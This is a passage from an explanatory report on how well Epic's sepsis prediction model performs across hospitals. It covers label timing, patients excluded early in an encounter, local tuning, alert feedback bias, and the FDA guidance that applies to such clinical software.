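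The label may also come too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, version 2's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before that point. The survey covered only a few cases, and clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case on paper than they would on a busy ward.

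### Sepsis before the first useful score

Epic advises against using scores from version 2 of its sepsis model in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. The excluded patients ranged from 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory to 30.1% at Michigan, partly because hospitals differ in how fast they can draw and process blood.

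These patients still had sepsis, and the model gave no usable warning. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity from 60% to 54% at Emory and to 42% at Michigan. A hospital that expects the model to find 60% of all its sepsis cases would therefore overestimate it. The loss may matter less than it seems, since clinicians may recognize sepsis without an alert in patients who arrive with it.

### Variation after local tuning

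Performance still varied widely among hospitals that had tuned version 2 to their own patients. This variation can't be attributed to distribution shift alone, because sepsis is also harder to predict at some hospitals than at others. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of these involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Including many brief, low-risk visits therefore raises the overall AUROC. In Wong and colleagues' study, Emory and MetroHealth had the shortest median stays and the highest AUROCs.

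Performance also varies by place of care. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They suggest that intensive care patients are harder to rank because nearly all are at high risk.

These studies evaluated each tuned model on patients from the same health system as its training data, so they test transfer to a later period more than transfer to a new hospital. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on patients from early 2023 and detected no decline from March to August 2024. To measure the effect of changing hospitals, researchers could run Michigan's tuned model on MetroHealth's patients and compare it with MetroHealth's own model.

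The evidence also doesn't show how much local tuning helps. Version 2 differs from version 1 in its algorithm, inputs and training label as well as in its tuning. The investigators judged both versions by Sepsis-3, which Epic had used to train only version 2. At Tufts, the untuned version 2 had a patient-level AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the four tuned models. Running the tuned and untuned forms on the same patients would show how much tuning helps, but Wong and colleagues had no results for the untuned form.

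Some hospitals also have too few encounters for tuning. Epic recommends using at least 35,000, according to Patel and colleagues. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had about 5,600 encounters each in five and a half months, so each would need almost three years to reach 35,000 on its own.

Feedback from alerts may also have biased the comparison. Version 2's alerts could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case, which would make its predictions look more accurate than those of the silent version 1. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. Version 2 also had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86 at Mass General Brigham and Tufts, where it ran silently and its alerts could not have affected care.

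None of these studies shows that version 2 saves lives. For version 1, Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after one hospital introduced alerts. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, which would lower the death rate even if no fewer patients died. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's that several organizations had published evidence of benefits to patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

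### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law excludes some clinical decision support software from that category. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion on January 6, 2026. Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision clarifies the rules without fundamentally loosening them.

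Under the revised guidance, the FDA generally doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), this leniency doesn't extend to software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event. This is not entirely clear, because, according to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of its earlier language on time-critical decisions but left some in place. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, lists sepsis alerts among the functions that the FDA still treats as devices.

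If a sepsis model is a device, retraining it can require a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the manufacturer specifies in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists three parts, illustrated here for a sepsis model:

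- **The planned changes**, such as yearly retraining on a hospital's latest records with the same inputs.
- **The methods for developing, validating and introducing them**, such as testing the old and new versions on recent patients and setting a new threshold.
- **An assessment of their impact**, including the risk of more missed cases or more false alerts.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make each listed change without a new application. Some changes still need one. For example, a plan that covered only retraining with the same inputs would not cover adding clinicians' notes as an input.

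FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, so neither the 2025 nor the 2026 guidance can require a hospital to validate a sepsis model on its own patients or to monitor it afterwards. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals do both, starting with a silent trial before any clinician sees an alert.
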